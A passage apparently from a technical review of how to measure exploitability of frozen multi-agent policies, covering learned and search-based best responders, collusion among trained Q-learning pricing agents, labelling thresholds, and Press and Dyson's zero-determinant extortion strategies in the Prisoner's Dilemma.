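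Poker researchers used a shortcut called local best response. As *OpenHoldem* (2020) describes it, the responder looks only one action ahead and assumes that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. This takes little computation, but the results can depend heavily on which bet sizes the responder may consider. Timbers and colleagues cite an example where changing these bet sizes raised the responder's measured winnings against the same policy from 496 to 3,763 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes).

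Timbers and colleagues replaced the shortcut with a method that combines search and learning. On each turn, the responder uses the opponent's frozen policy to calculate how likely each possible hidden hand is, given the opponent's play so far. It samples a hand from this distribution and simulates the game forward, using the same policy to choose the opponent's actions. Neural networks guide the search towards promising actions and estimate the value of positions where a simulation stops. After many simulations, the responder plays an action that the search tried often. The networks are trained on the outcomes of complete games. Each experiment used about 132 of Google's specialised AI chips.

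They checked the method on policies simple enough that the exact answer was available. The table shows the limit hold'em results as the responders' total winnings across the two seats, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Frozen policy | Exact best response | Local best response | Search with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,330 | 2,310 | 2,270 |
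| Random play | 8,800 | 5,690 | 7,960 |

The new method reached 90% of the exact value against random play, where local best response reached 65%. Local best response did slightly better against a policy that always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is true of that policy. In most of the other games that Timbers and colleagues tried, the new method won at least 95% of what it could have won from a random player. Its lowest score in poker was 77%, against a policy that always raises in no-limit hold'em. Timbers and colleagues consider this an underestimate because they compared the result with an upper bound instead of an exact value.

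All these games are zero-sum, and the method has to list every hidden situation that fits what the responder has seen. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions with Generative Best Response. A third neural network learns to produce plausible hidden situations from the responder's observations, which replaces the full list. Only the responder learns, and it plays each training game against a fixed opponent drawn from a given mixture at the start. During the game, it uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about which opponent it is facing.

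Li and colleagues used the method to train agents for Deal or No Deal, a general-sum game where two players divide books, hats and basketballs, and each player has their own private values for the items. When these agents negotiated with people, the best of them achieved a joint payoff comparable to what people achieved with each other. This shows that the method can produce capable negotiators, but not how close their replies were to exact best responses, which an evaluator would need to know.

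### A search opponent in the Coin Game

In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) used a searching responder to test the exploitability of agents trained with POLA, a successor to the LOLA method described earlier. POLA anticipates only a few of its opponent's learning steps, so they suspected that an opponent that optimized for longer could exploit it. Their own method, Best Response Shaping (BRS), trains an agent against a "detective", an opponent that learns to approximate the best response to whatever agent it faces.

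In a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the detective can be a plain tree search. It branches on both of its own actions in each round, giving 64 paths, samples the agent's replies from the agent's policy, and follows the path with the highest return. This is an exact best response to a deterministic agent, but it can overestimate the achievable return against a stochastic one because the search chooses a path after the agent's replies have been sampled.

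The BRS agents learned tit-for-tat. In this version of the game, each player scores −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and a lone defector scores 0. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the sixth and last, which scores −5 in total, compared with −6 from cooperating throughout. An evaluator who sees a responder defect at the end of a short game should therefore check whether it did so because the final round was known.

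For the Coin Game, played for 50 steps on a 3 × 3 grid, the researchers trained the detective as a neural network but used a separate tree search for the evaluation. Before each move, this search simulated many continuations of the game against the frozen agent. It always cooperated with BRS agents, but against POLA agents it earned more by sometimes taking their coins than it would have by always cooperating.

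Testing only against a fixed defector would have suggested the opposite ranking, with POLA agents slightly better protected than BRS agents. Against an opponent that always took the nearest coin, POLA agents scored −0.03 on average, BRS agents −0.11, and an unconditional cooperator −0.31. Matches between POLA and BRS agents suggest why the search could still exploit POLA agents. When a POLA agent had cooperated and its BRS partner had defected, the POLA agent cooperated again in 50 of 72 cases. When the roles were reversed, the BRS agent cooperated again in only 152 of 950.

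The results come from three training runs of BRS and six of POLA, with 32 games for each pair of agents. Two of the POLA runs produced agents that exploited others and couldn't cooperate with their own copies, and the other four produced more cooperative agents that the search could exploit. The evidence against POLA is stronger than the evidence for BRS, because an agent is exploitable if the search earns more by defecting against it, but the search may settle on cooperation only because it missed an exploit.

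### Retraining a learner

Evaluators can also train a new agent by reinforcement learning with the frozen policy as its only partner. *OpenHoldem* proposes doing this for poker and then playing the two against each other to measure the new agent's winnings. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained such an agent in the Coins experiment mentioned earlier and proposed the method as a further measure of exploitability.

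In one experiment, a selfish Learner was trained from scratch against a Teacher whose policy was frozen. With a purely cooperative Teacher, the Learner learned to take coins of both colours. With a selfish Teacher, it learned the same behaviour much more slowly, because the Teacher was already skilled at taking coins and left it few rewards to learn from. With amTFT as the Teacher, the Learner learned to cooperate.

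Evaluators can mistake a policy that is hard to learn against for one that is hard to exploit. In the slow case, if the researchers had stopped early, the Learner's poor results would have reflected its inexperience rather than a limit on what a responder could earn.

The retraining also failed altogether in the paper's version of Pong. There, the threat of punishment can make cooperation worthwhile only if a partner values the distant future highly, and the learning algorithm was unstable under that condition. The missing result matters because the average rewards in the paper's appendix already left it unclear whether amTFT gives a partner any reason to cooperate in Pong.

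### What a learned responder proves

Write b̂ for a learned responder and b for an exact best response to the frozen policy π₁. By definition, b earns at least as much as any other opponent, so

$$u_2(\pi_1,\hat b)\le u_2(\pi_1,b)$$

The learned responder's payoff is therefore a lower bound on what an opponent can achieve. Subtracting the current partner's payoff from it gives a lower bound on the opponent's deviation gain. Timbers and colleagues point out that this holds however the responder was produced. An evaluator who can't see the policy's probabilities can estimate them by querying it repeatedly, and errors in the estimate only weaken the responder. But the payoff has to come from actual matches, because the responder's own value estimates can be too high.

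In a zero-sum game, the same matches also give a lower bound on the harm to the policy, since the responder's gain is the policy's loss. This bound doesn't hold in general-sum games, because a better responder may do more or less harm. The standing game has an example of each, with all values averaged over start states.

| Frozen policy | Responder | Responder earns | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
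| Tit-for-tat | Always defect (half-trained) | 23.15 | 20.8 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate (exact) | 57.8 | 60.2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Win-stay lose-shift (half-trained) | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Always defect (exact) | 59.25 | 11.75 |

An evaluator who stopped training too early would conclude that tit-for-tat is badly exploited and that win-stay lose-shift is safe. The second mistake is much harder to notice, because a responder that copies win-stay lose-shift earns 98.4% of the highest possible value but reveals none of the harm that a best response would do. That percentage is higher than the search by Timbers and colleagues achieved in several of its own tests.

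The policy's payoff against a learned responder is an upper bound on its security value, as is its payoff against any opponent. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the payoff that cooperative robustness measures.

### Checks on a learned responder

The evaluator should first run the whole procedure on policies for which the correct answer is known. Timbers and colleagues found simple poker policies particularly helpful while developing their method. In a general-sum game, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift are good test cases because value iteration gives both players' exact payoffs. A small version of the target game, with fewer prices or a smaller grid, can also be used.

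The score of any known exploit is a lower bound on the best response's score. Before trusting a new responder, the evaluator should therefore play the frozen policy against a permanent defector, a cooperator, a copy of itself and any exploit that has worked on similar policies. If one of them scores higher than the new responder, the training has failed, and the evaluator should report the higher score. Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament results already give such lower bounds for Coins. Their trained defector averaged 109 per game against the cooperative policy. Against amTFT, the cooperative policy averaged 65 and the defector 32, so a learner that scores 50 against amTFT can't be a best responder, even though it does much better than the defector.

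The evaluator should do several training runs with different random seeds, because a single run can settle on a mediocre reply. The best run gives the lower bound, but the evaluator should measure it again in fresh matches, since the highest of several noisy averages is likely to be partly luck. For the harm, the evaluator should report the policy's payoff against every responder whose own payoff is close to the best. If two responders earn almost the same but the policy gets 58 against one and 12 against the other, an average would hide the 12, which is the most important result.

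Training budgets should grow until the responder's payoff stops rising. In Coins, the original self-play training took 40,000 games of about 500 steps each, about 20 million steps in total, and learning was slower against a skilled selfish partner than against a cooperative one. A flat payoff curve doesn't prove that the responder has found a best response, because a responder that has settled on steady cooperation may never try the two defections in a row that beat win-stay lose-shift. Starting some runs from a known exploit instead of an untrained network makes this failure less likely.

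Some runs can also reward the responder slightly for lowering the policy's payoff, so that it resembles the mildly spiteful opponent discussed earlier. Against win-stay lose-shift at a temptation of 4.8, subtracting 0.03 times the policy's payoff from the responder's objective makes permanent defection from CC score higher than steady cooperation (58.7 versus 58.2). Tit-for-tat passes the same test easily because its threshold weight is about 0.77.

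## Read the values together: cooperation, competitive settling or exploitation

A best-response calculation gives the evaluator two values, one for the policy and one for its best responder. Either can mislead when read alone. In the standing game, the best responder to win-stay lose-shift averages 59.25, the same as each of two unconditional cooperators. The evaluator needs the policy's own value, 11.75, to see that the responder earned this by defecting in every round.

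### The reading rule

In Luo and colleagues' interpretation, a policy cooperates robustly if its two values of cooperative robustness are both high and close together, since an opponent that cares only about its own payoff chooses to cooperate with it. If both are low, play tends to settle at the competitive outcome, so the policy is hard to exploit but gains little. If the values are very unequal, one player, typically the responder, is exploiting the other.

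To decide what counts as high, low or close, an evaluator can put each player's value on a scale from the competitive benchmark to the cooperative one:

$$x=\frac{\bar V^{\pi_1|\pi_b}-N_1}{M_1-N_1},\qquad y=\frac{\bar V^{\pi_b|\pi_1}-N_2}{M_2-N_2}$$

Here x belongs to the policy and y to its best responder. N₁ is player 1's average value over the start states if both players choose the competitive action in every later round, and M₁ is the same average if both choose the cooperative action. N₂ and M₂ are the corresponding averages for the responder. In the standing Prisoner's Dilemma, both players have N = 21.25 and M = 59.25, so one percentage point is 0.38 units of value.

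The scale resembles the Collusion Index but measures each player separately, which matters when their situations differ. For example, two sellers with different unit costs earn different payoffs under full collusion, but each is at 100% of its own scale.

In the standing game, y can't fall below 0%, because the responder can always defect. The policy's x can't fall below −50%, which means earning nothing after the start state. x and y can't add up to more than 200%, because mutual cooperation gives the highest joint payoff.

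### A procedure with thresholds

The rule is then a short procedure. The thresholds are suggestions, and an evaluator with a reason to tighten them can do so before computing any values.

1. Compute the best response, counting ties against the policy, and average both players' values over the start states.
2. Convert the averages to x and y.
3. If y exceeds x by more than 50 points, classify the result as exploitation.
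4. If x and y are both at least 75% and differ by at most 25 points, classify it as robust cooperation.
5. If x and y are both within 10 points of 0%, classify it as competitive settling.
6. In all other cases, give no label and examine the values from each start state.

The procedure leaves some cases unlabeled, including policies that earn much more than their own best responder, which may indicate extortion. The table shows the results of the procedure for the five policies. The first column of values is each policy's average payoff when it plays with a copy of itself.

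| Policy | With a copy | Against its best responder | Best responder's value | x and y | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 59.25 | 2.25 | 97.25 | −50% and 200% | Exploitation |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 58.3 | 11.75 | 59.25 | −25% and 100% | Exploitation |
| Always defect | 21.25 | 21.25 | 21.25 | 0% and 0% | Competitive settling |
| Grim | 30.75 | 30.75 | 30.75 | 25% and 25% | No label |
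| Tit-for-tat | 45 | 60.2 | 57.8 | 102.5% and 96.3% | Robust cooperation |

Always-cooperate has the worst result the game allows. Both exploited policies have a negative x, so the players using them would have earned more with always-defect. Tit-for-tat earns more against always-cooperate, its best responder, than against a less forgiving copy of itself.

Any threshold for "high" between 26% and 96% would leave all five readings unchanged. But lowering the temptation payoff from 5 to 4.89 would change the reading for win-stay lose-shift from exploitation to robust cooperation.

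### Why Grim ends up in the middle

Grim's 25% is an average over four start states, none of which produces weak cooperation. From CC, both players earn 60, which is 100% on a scale calculated separately for each start state. The other three states lead to permanent defection, which scores 0%.

An evaluator who looked only at the cooperative start would see no difference between Grim and tit-for-tat, since each would earn 60, as would its best responder. The other three readings would stay the same.

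For many trained pairs, the start state matters much less. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in a pricing game with 15 prices and froze their policies. In 914 pairs, or 89%, all 225 start states led to the same resting point or repeating cycle of prices. When the researchers forced one seller to change its price for a round, the pair usually returned to its earlier pattern, in about five rounds on average. An average over start states therefore describes most of these pairs well.

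That finding concerns agents playing their training partners. A best responder may steer play into states that the policy rarely visited in training, and the policy may have several resting points there. The evaluator therefore still needs to check each start state separately when the policy plays the best responder.

### High values make only the responder's side stable

Luo and colleagues add that two policies with high and comparable values are "stable against unilateral deviations". The responder can't gain by deviating because it already plays a best response, but the policy under study might gain by deviating.

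Tit-for-tat is a counterexample. Its only best response from every start state is always-cooperate, but an owner who replaced tit-for-tat with always-defect against always-cooperate would average 97.25 instead of 60.2. The opponent's average would drop from 57.8 to 2.25. One player in the pair with the best reading in the table can therefore gain 37.05 by defecting.

The procedure left Grim without a label, yet Grim and its best responder have the two-sided stability that tit-for-tat and its best responder lack. Grim's best response from every start state is a copy of Grim, so neither player can gain by changing its policy, wherever play begins. Game theorists call such a pair a subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical study of Q-learning firms, draws a similar distinction among policies that keep prices high. The policies it calls naive collusion are generally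 not a Nash equilibrium, while grim-trigger policies are subgame perfect if the firms value the future enough.

Whether one-sided stability is enough depends on who can still change policy. If the owner of tit-for-tat has committed to it, only the responder's incentives matter. If the owner can replace it, as a firm can replace its pricing software, the evaluator should run a second best-response calculation against the responder. The policy's own deviation gain is 0 for always-defect and Grim, 9.5 for win-stay lose-shift, 19 for always-cooperate and 37.05 for tit-for-tat. The owners of win-stay lose-shift and always-cooperate, the two exploited policies, could recover these amounts by defending themselves, while the owner of tit-for-tat could gain 37.05 by exploiting a partner that does not defend itself.

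### Stability in trained pricing pairs

For each agent in their trained pairs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held the partner's policy fixed and used dynamic programming to compute the most the agent could earn from the point where play had settled. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response to their partner. Both agents were doing so in one pair, only one agent in 122 pairs, and neither agent in the remaining 901. The best deviation would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 93.7% at most.

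A simpler test, in which one agent undercuts its partner for a single round and then returns to its learned policy, would have missed most of this. The researchers ran that test too, and the deviation lost money in 946 of the 1,024 pairs because the partner's reaction cost more over the following rounds than the undercut had earned. Emilio Calvano and colleagues had earlier reported that about half of their training sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the different results to the deviations considered. They read the earlier test as looking for gains from changing one step at a time, while theirs allowed an agent to leave the path and keep deviating.

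Testing a slightly longer deviation doesn't rule out a profitable best response either. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that 83% of the deviations that were unprofitable for one round were still unprofitable when repeated for five, and that the exceptions gained only hundredths of a percent. That study used a different training method, so its gains can't be compared directly with the 17.5%. And repeating the same undercut five times is still a fixed plan, whereas a best responder can choose a new price after every reaction.

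The 17.5% average gain could be inflated by incomplete training, because the main experiment stopped after 2 million steps whether or not the policies had stopped changing. The researchers therefore trained five more pairs until their policies were stable. Their average gain was 10.4%, which suggests that longer training reduces the incentive to deviate but doesn't remove it. Five pairs are too few to estimate the size of the reduction.

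These results are compatible with the finding of Luo and colleagues that Q-learning can produce policies that collude even with their best responders, because a responder can gain without lowering the policy's value. For example, when a best responder replaces one of two copies of tit-for-tat, both players' values rise.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether the trained agents would sustain cooperation with an opponent that enforces it. They matched each agent with a grim-trigger seller, which charges a high price until its rival undercuts it and then charges the competitive price forever. Play started from the cooperative price. Within four rounds, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77%) had undercut this seller, and they never returned to cooperation. Such an agent may collude well with its training partner but still abandon cooperation when an unfamiliar opponent offers it.

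### Sorting 1,000 trained policies

Luo and colleagues used both measures to sort their own policies. They ran 500 training games with different random seeds, varying the learning rate and the amount of exploration, and kept both players' Q-learning policies from each game. They scored each of the 1,000 policies by its own average value, once with its training partner and once against its best responder. They then divided the policies into thirds on each score and defined three categories.

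| Category | With the training partner | Against the best responder | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | Bottom third | Middle third | Little collusion, but some protection |
| Colluding | Top third | Bottom third | Collusion that a best responder can exploit |
| Robustly colluding | Top third | Top third | Collusion that survives a best responder |

With only four prices to choose from, the policies formed three distinct clusters that matched these categories. The four prices were the competitive price, the monopoly price, one halfway between them and one below the competitive price. The less collusive policies typically charged the competitive price. The clusters were probably so distinct partly because each pair of policies had few prices to settle on.

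Luo and colleagues plot the policies for 15 price levels but don't claim distinct clusters. With that many levels, a pair can settle on many intermediate prices. It also may not settle on fixed prices: Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that about 40% of their pairs ended in a repeating cycle. With 15 levels, the boundaries between categories may therefore come from the division into thirds rather than from natural gaps between policies.

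At least a third of the policies have no label, because the categories exclude any policy that scores in the middle third with its training partner. They also exclude policies in the bottom third on both scores, which neither collude nor protect themselves. These gaps are reasonable because Luo and colleagues wanted to draw representative strategies for a larger game between strategies. But they don't report how many policies each category contains, so we can't tell from the categories how often Q-learning produces robust collusion.

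Each score also uses only one of the two values in its pair. Luo and colleagues justify this by a "strong correlation between the two dimensions of PC and CR", but give no coefficient. They most likely mean that the two players' values within each pair rise and fall together. If they meant that policies that do well with partners also do well against best responders, few policies would fall into the colluding category, whose members are high on one score and low on the other.

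Reporting only the policy's own value can hide exploitation. For example, a policy with a longer memory might tolerate defection in two of every three rounds but defect forever if the opponent defects more often. Its best responder defects exactly that two-thirds of the time and averages about 4.33 per round, while the policy averages 1. Always-defect also averages 1 against its best responder, so only the responder's value distinguishes exploitation from competitive settling.

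### What a third means

Luo and colleagues repeated the sorting for 1,000 policies trained with UCB, which generally colluded but were less robust than the Q-learning policies. In one test, they added an untrained Q-learner to a set of competing UCB strategies. The learner started from random values and learned as it played. Most of the pretrained Q-learning strategies could easily exploit it, but it was a best response to most of the UCB strategies.

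The category names hide this difference because Luo and colleagues calculated the thirds separately for each algorithm. A UCB policy in the top third against best responders is robust compared with other UCB policies, but it might have been in a lower third among the Q-learning policies. About a third of each pool is in the top third, however robust the pool is overall.

As an extreme example, suppose every training run in the standing game pairs win-stay lose-shift with always-cooperate. The win-stay lose-shift policies average 78.25 with their training partners and 11.75 against their best responders, while the always-cooperate policies average 30.75 and 2.25. The top third on each score would contain only win-stay lose-shift, so any policy labelled robustly colluding would score little more than half the value of mutual defection against its best responder. If the researchers then added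 enough runs that produced tit-for-tat, the same win-stay lose-shift policies would lose the label even though they had not changed.

*Against quantiles* (Bennette and Vickers, 2012) calls the usual division of measurements into thirds, quarters or fifths "highly problematic" for epidemiology. Grouping also discards information. *Categorisation of built environment characteristics* reports that splitting a normally distributed variable at its median loses about as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data. When trained policies are grouped into thirds, a policy just inside the top third counts the same as the best in the pool, while one just outside it may get no label.

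However, Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, considered three groups of equal size a reasonable choice because researchers can decide on them without examining the data. He objected to cut-offs that researchers choose after seeing which ones work well. The same objection applies to fixed thresholds. If an evaluator lowers the line for "high" from 75% to 70% because many policies score 72%, the labels depend on the pool again.

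### Fixed cut-offs for the three categories

The procedure above can replace the thirds if the evaluator also converts the policy's value with its training partner to the same scale, giving a value p.

| Category | With the training partner | Reading against the best responder |
|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | p within 10 points of 0% | Competitive settling |
| Colluding | p at least 75% | Exploitation |
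| Robustly colluding | p at least 75% | Robust cooperation |

In the pricing game with unit costs of 1, the benchmarks are 0.22 and 0.34 per round, so the 75% line is at 0.31 and competitive settling covers roughly 0.21 to 0.23. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted values are 20 times as large, apart from a small correction for the start state's payoff. None of these values depends on which algorithm produced the policies.

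In the standing game, two copies of win-stay lose-shift would both count as colluding, with p at 97.5%. If tit-for-tat trained with always-cooperate, tit-for-tat would count as robustly colluding and always-cooperate as colluding. If tit-for-tat trained with a copy of itself, its p would be only 62.5% and it would get no label, although it would behave the same against a best responder. Because the thresholds are fixed, a policy's label doesn't depend on the rest of the pool, but it still depends on the training partner.

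Fixed cut-offs can leave a category empty, so thirds may be better for researchers who need examples of each type. An empty category would be a useful result for someone comparing algorithms, because with fixed cut-offs the share of robustly colluding policies could be 2% for one algorithm and 40% for another. The evaluator should also report how many policies have no label, and how many labels change if every cut-off moves by 10 points.

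Fixed cut-offs are reliable only if their benchmarks are accurate. In the pricing game, both benchmarks come from a known demand formula. In a larger game, the evaluator may know only the best joint payoff that any trained pair has reached so far. If a later pair does better, the cooperative benchmark rises and some policies may drop below the 75% line. Publishing both raw values for every policy, along with the benchmarks, lets others recalculate the labels.

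## Detect policies that profit from their own best responder

When a policy and its best responder earn very different amounts, the responder usually earns more. But the policy can also earn more, even though the responder does best by cooperating in every round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a policy can achieve this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with moves based only on the previous round, which they called extortion.

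### A payoff relation that one player can enforce

Write v with a subscript for the share of rounds that a long game spends in each state, with the policy's own action first. A player that switches from cooperation to defection has to switch back before it can do so again. In the long run, both kinds of switch therefore happen equally often:

$$(1-p_{CC})\,v_{CC}+(1-p_{CD})\,v_{CD}=p_{DC}\,v_{DC}+p_{DD}\,v_{DD}$$

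Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, prove that this holds whatever the opponent does. Now suppose the policy sets its four probabilities by the rule

$$\tilde p_s=\phi\big[(r_1(s)-P)-\chi\,(r_2(s)-P)\big]$$

Here r₁(s) and r₂(s) are the two players' payoffs in state s. After CC and CD, p̃ is the probability of cooperating minus 1, and after DC and DD it is the probability itself. Multiply each p̃ by the share of rounds spent in its state and add up the four products. The total is zero because the switches balance. The right-hand sides add up to the same expression in the long-run payoffs u₁ and u₂, so

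$$u_1-P=\chi\,(u_2-P)$$

The policy's gain over mutual defection is always χ times the opponent's gain, where χ is the extortion factor. A policy extorts if χ is above 1. Press and Dyson derived this relationship by setting a determinant to zero, so they called such policies zero-determinant strategies. The number φ only sets how strongly the policy reacts, and must be small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the rule gives tit-for-tat in the standing game.

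### A factor of 3 in the standing game

For a factor of 3, φ can be at most 1/13. Press and Dyson use half of that, 1/26.

| State | Own payoff minus 1 | Opponent's payoff minus 1 | Own minus 3 × opponent's | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the opponent always cooperates, play moves between CC and DC. The extortioner leaves CC with probability 2/13 and returns with probability 7/26, so it spends 7/11 of the rounds in CC and 4/11 in DC. It earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 per round. The opponent earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner's gain over 1 is 30/11 and the opponent's is 10/11, which gives the required ratio of 3.

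| Opponent | Extortioner earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates on a coin toss | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

No opponent can earn more than 21/11. If one did, the extortioner would earn more than 41/11 under the enforced ratio, and no mixture of the four outcomes produces both payoffs.

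The extortioner gains less from each further increase in the extortion factor. Its payoff approaches 13/3, about 4.33, while its partner's falls towards 1, where the partner no longer has any reason to cooperate.

### The sign of the gap

A policy that tolerates one defection in every four rounds, and punishes any further defection forever, earns 2.25 against its best responder, which earns 3.5. A zero-determinant policy with a factor of 2 reverses these payoffs, earning 3.5 while its best responder earns 2.25. Both gaps are 62.5 points on the earlier scale from competitive to cooperative play. An evaluator who looked only at the size of the gap would label both policies exploited, although the second policy exploits its best responder.

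With a factor of 3, the policy's score x is 136% and the responder's score y is 45%. With the discount factor of 0.95 and values averaged over start states, always cooperating is still the best response, and the scores are 139% and 42%. The earlier procedure labels a result as exploitation only if y exceeds x, so it doesn't mislabel this policy, but it leaves it unlabeled. We can add a step that classifies the result as extortion if x exceeds y by more than 50 percentage points.

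In the undiscounted game, this step catches factors above about 1.71. Factors up to about 1.29 pass as robust cooperation. For example, a factor of 1.25 gives the policy 3.17 and its partner 2.74. An evaluator who considers that unfair needs a tighter limit on the gap between the two payoffs.

The label also covers policies that extort by other means. For example, a policy can defect every fourth round and threaten to defect permanently if its partner ever defects. This policy also earns 3.5 and leaves its best responder 2.25.

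For some zero-determinant policies, the sign of the gap depends only on how the evaluator breaks ties. Press and Dyson showed that a policy can fix its opponent's payoff at any level between 1 and 3. One that cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 after CC, CD, DC and DD gives every opponent exactly 2, so every opponent is a best responder. The policy itself earns 3.67 if the opponent always cooperates and 0.75 if it always defects. It therefore looks exploited if the evaluator breaks ties against it and extortionate if the evaluator breaks them in its favour. Neither label is informative, so the evaluator should report the whole range.

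### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues classify policies by what they guarantee against every possible opponent. A partner never defects first, and whenever it earns less than R, its opponent also earns less than R. A rival, which they call a competitive strategy, never earns less than its opponent. Murase and Baek call this property defensible.

A policy that looks back one round and never defects first is a partner exactly when

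$$\gamma(T-R)\,p_{DD}+(1-\gamma)(T-R)<\gamma(R-P)(1-p_{CD})$$

$$\gamma(T-R)\,p_{DC}+(1-\gamma)(T-R)<\gamma(R-S)(1-p_{CD})$$

Each inequality means that one particular opponent earns less than R. The opponent for the upper inequality always defects, while the one for the lower inequality defects in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and otherwise cooperates. An evaluator can therefore establish a guarantee against every opponent by testing only these two.

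For win-stay lose-shift, the upper inequality requires γ > (T − R)/(R − P). With the standing payoffs, the right-hand side is 1, so the policy is not a partner at any discount factor below 1. At a discount factor of 0.95, it becomes a partner when T is below 4.9, which matches the threshold from value iteration at which its best responder stops defecting.

Without discounting, a policy that looks back one round is a rival if p_DD = 0, p_CD + p_DC ≤ 1 and p_CD < 1. The players' payoffs differ by 5(v_DC − v_CD), and because switches again balance, a policy that meets these conditions can't spend more rounds in CD than in DC. The four deterministic policies that qualify, out of 16, are tit-for-tat, Grim, always-defect and a policy that cooperates only after DC. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* marks the same four as rivals. The factor-3 extortioner also qualifies,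 since its p_CD + p_DC is 1/2 + 7/26, or about 0.77.

The table compares the criteria with the payoffs against a best responder. The payoffs are long-run averages for play that starts from CC, and ties count against the policy.

| Policy | Partner | Rival | Policy and best responder earn | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | no | no | 0 and 5 | Exploitation |
| Win-stay lose-shift | no | no | 0.5 and 3 | Exploitation |
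| Tit-for-tat | yes | yes | 3 and 3 | Robust cooperation |
| Grim | yes | yes | 3 and 3 | Robust cooperation |
| Always defect | no | yes | 1 and 1 | Competitive settling |
| Extortion, factor 3 | no | yes | 3.73 and 1.91 | Extortion |

A partner always earns R against its best responder, however ties are broken. A rival never earns less than its best responder, but this is true of extortion, competitive settling and cooperation alike, so the payoffs themselves are needed to tell them apart.

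The criteria are also all-or-nothing. At a temptation of 4.8 and a discount factor of 0.95, win-stay lose-shift is a partner, although an opponent can greatly reduce its payoff while giving up very little of its own. With any discounting, no policy can be both a partner and a rival. A partner has to open with cooperation, but a rival has to open with defection, because otherwise a permanent defector would finish slightly ahead of it.

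### Fitting extortion to learned policies

Training can produce extortion without anyone programming it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents to influence how simpler learners change their policies. Even agents that started out always defecting learned to draw these learners into unfair cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned Press and Dyson's extortion policies. For each agent, they searched for the χ and φ whose extortion policy was closest to the agent's four probabilities of cooperating, measured by the sum of squared differences. They repeated this for 64 training runs and for 64 policies with random probabilities. Extortion policies fitted the learned policies well and the random ones poorly. The researchers did not expect a perfect match, because their game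 had a discount factor of 0.999 and the agents maximized their payoffs over the opponent's whole learning process.

However, random policies are an easy comparison to beat. Tit-for-tat fits perfectly with a factor of 1, so a close fit alone can't distinguish an extortioner from a fair policy. The published comparison shows only how close the fits were, so the unequal payoffs are stronger evidence of extortion.

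Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, estimate the four probabilities from recorded play, so their method also works for policies with longer memories. They then find the α and β that minimize

$$\sum_s\big[\tilde p_s-\alpha\,(r_1(s)-P)-\beta\,(r_2(s)-P)\big]^2$$

The remaining sum is the squared distance from extortion, and the fitted factor is −β/α. An evaluator needs both a small distance and a factor above 1 to suspect extortion, as the standing policies show.

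| Policy | Squared distance | Fitted factor |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, factor 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0.06 | −2.9 |
| Grim | 0.24 | 16 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.24 | 16 |
| Always cooperate | 1.24 | 0.06 |

Always-defect is close to the extortion policies but has a negative extortion factor. Win-stay lose-shift has a high factor, but it is too far from the extortion policies for that factor to be meaningful.

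Using a distance makes the test less sensitive to noise. In one 20-round match, a policy with an extortion factor of 2 and true cooperation probabilities of 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 cooperated at rates of 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0. These rates fail the exact conditions for extortion, but their squared distance is only 0.04 and the fitted factor is 1.94. With much more play, Knight and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.0022 for a policy whose true factor was 3.

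The choice of opponent matters more, because an extortioner's best responder always cooperates, so their match never shows how the extortioner reacts to defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the policy's overall rate of cooperation. For the factor-3 extortioner, this would raise the squared distance from 0 to about 0.41. An evaluator who has the policy should put it in all four states and read the probabilities directly. An evaluator who doesn't have it needs an opponent that sometimes defects.

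Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament with 204 strategies and found that the highest scorers extorted weaker strategies but cooperated with one another. A distance averaged over all opponents would hide this difference, so the evaluator should report the distance separately for each opponent.

### Opponents who refuse, and other extortioners

An extortioner gets its large share only if the opponent cooperates. An opponent that switches from always cooperating to always defecting loses 0.91 per round and reduces the factor-3 extortioner's payoff by 2.73 per round. If the extortioner never changes its policy, this sacrifice achieves nothing. Press and Dyson compare the case where it can change to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off.

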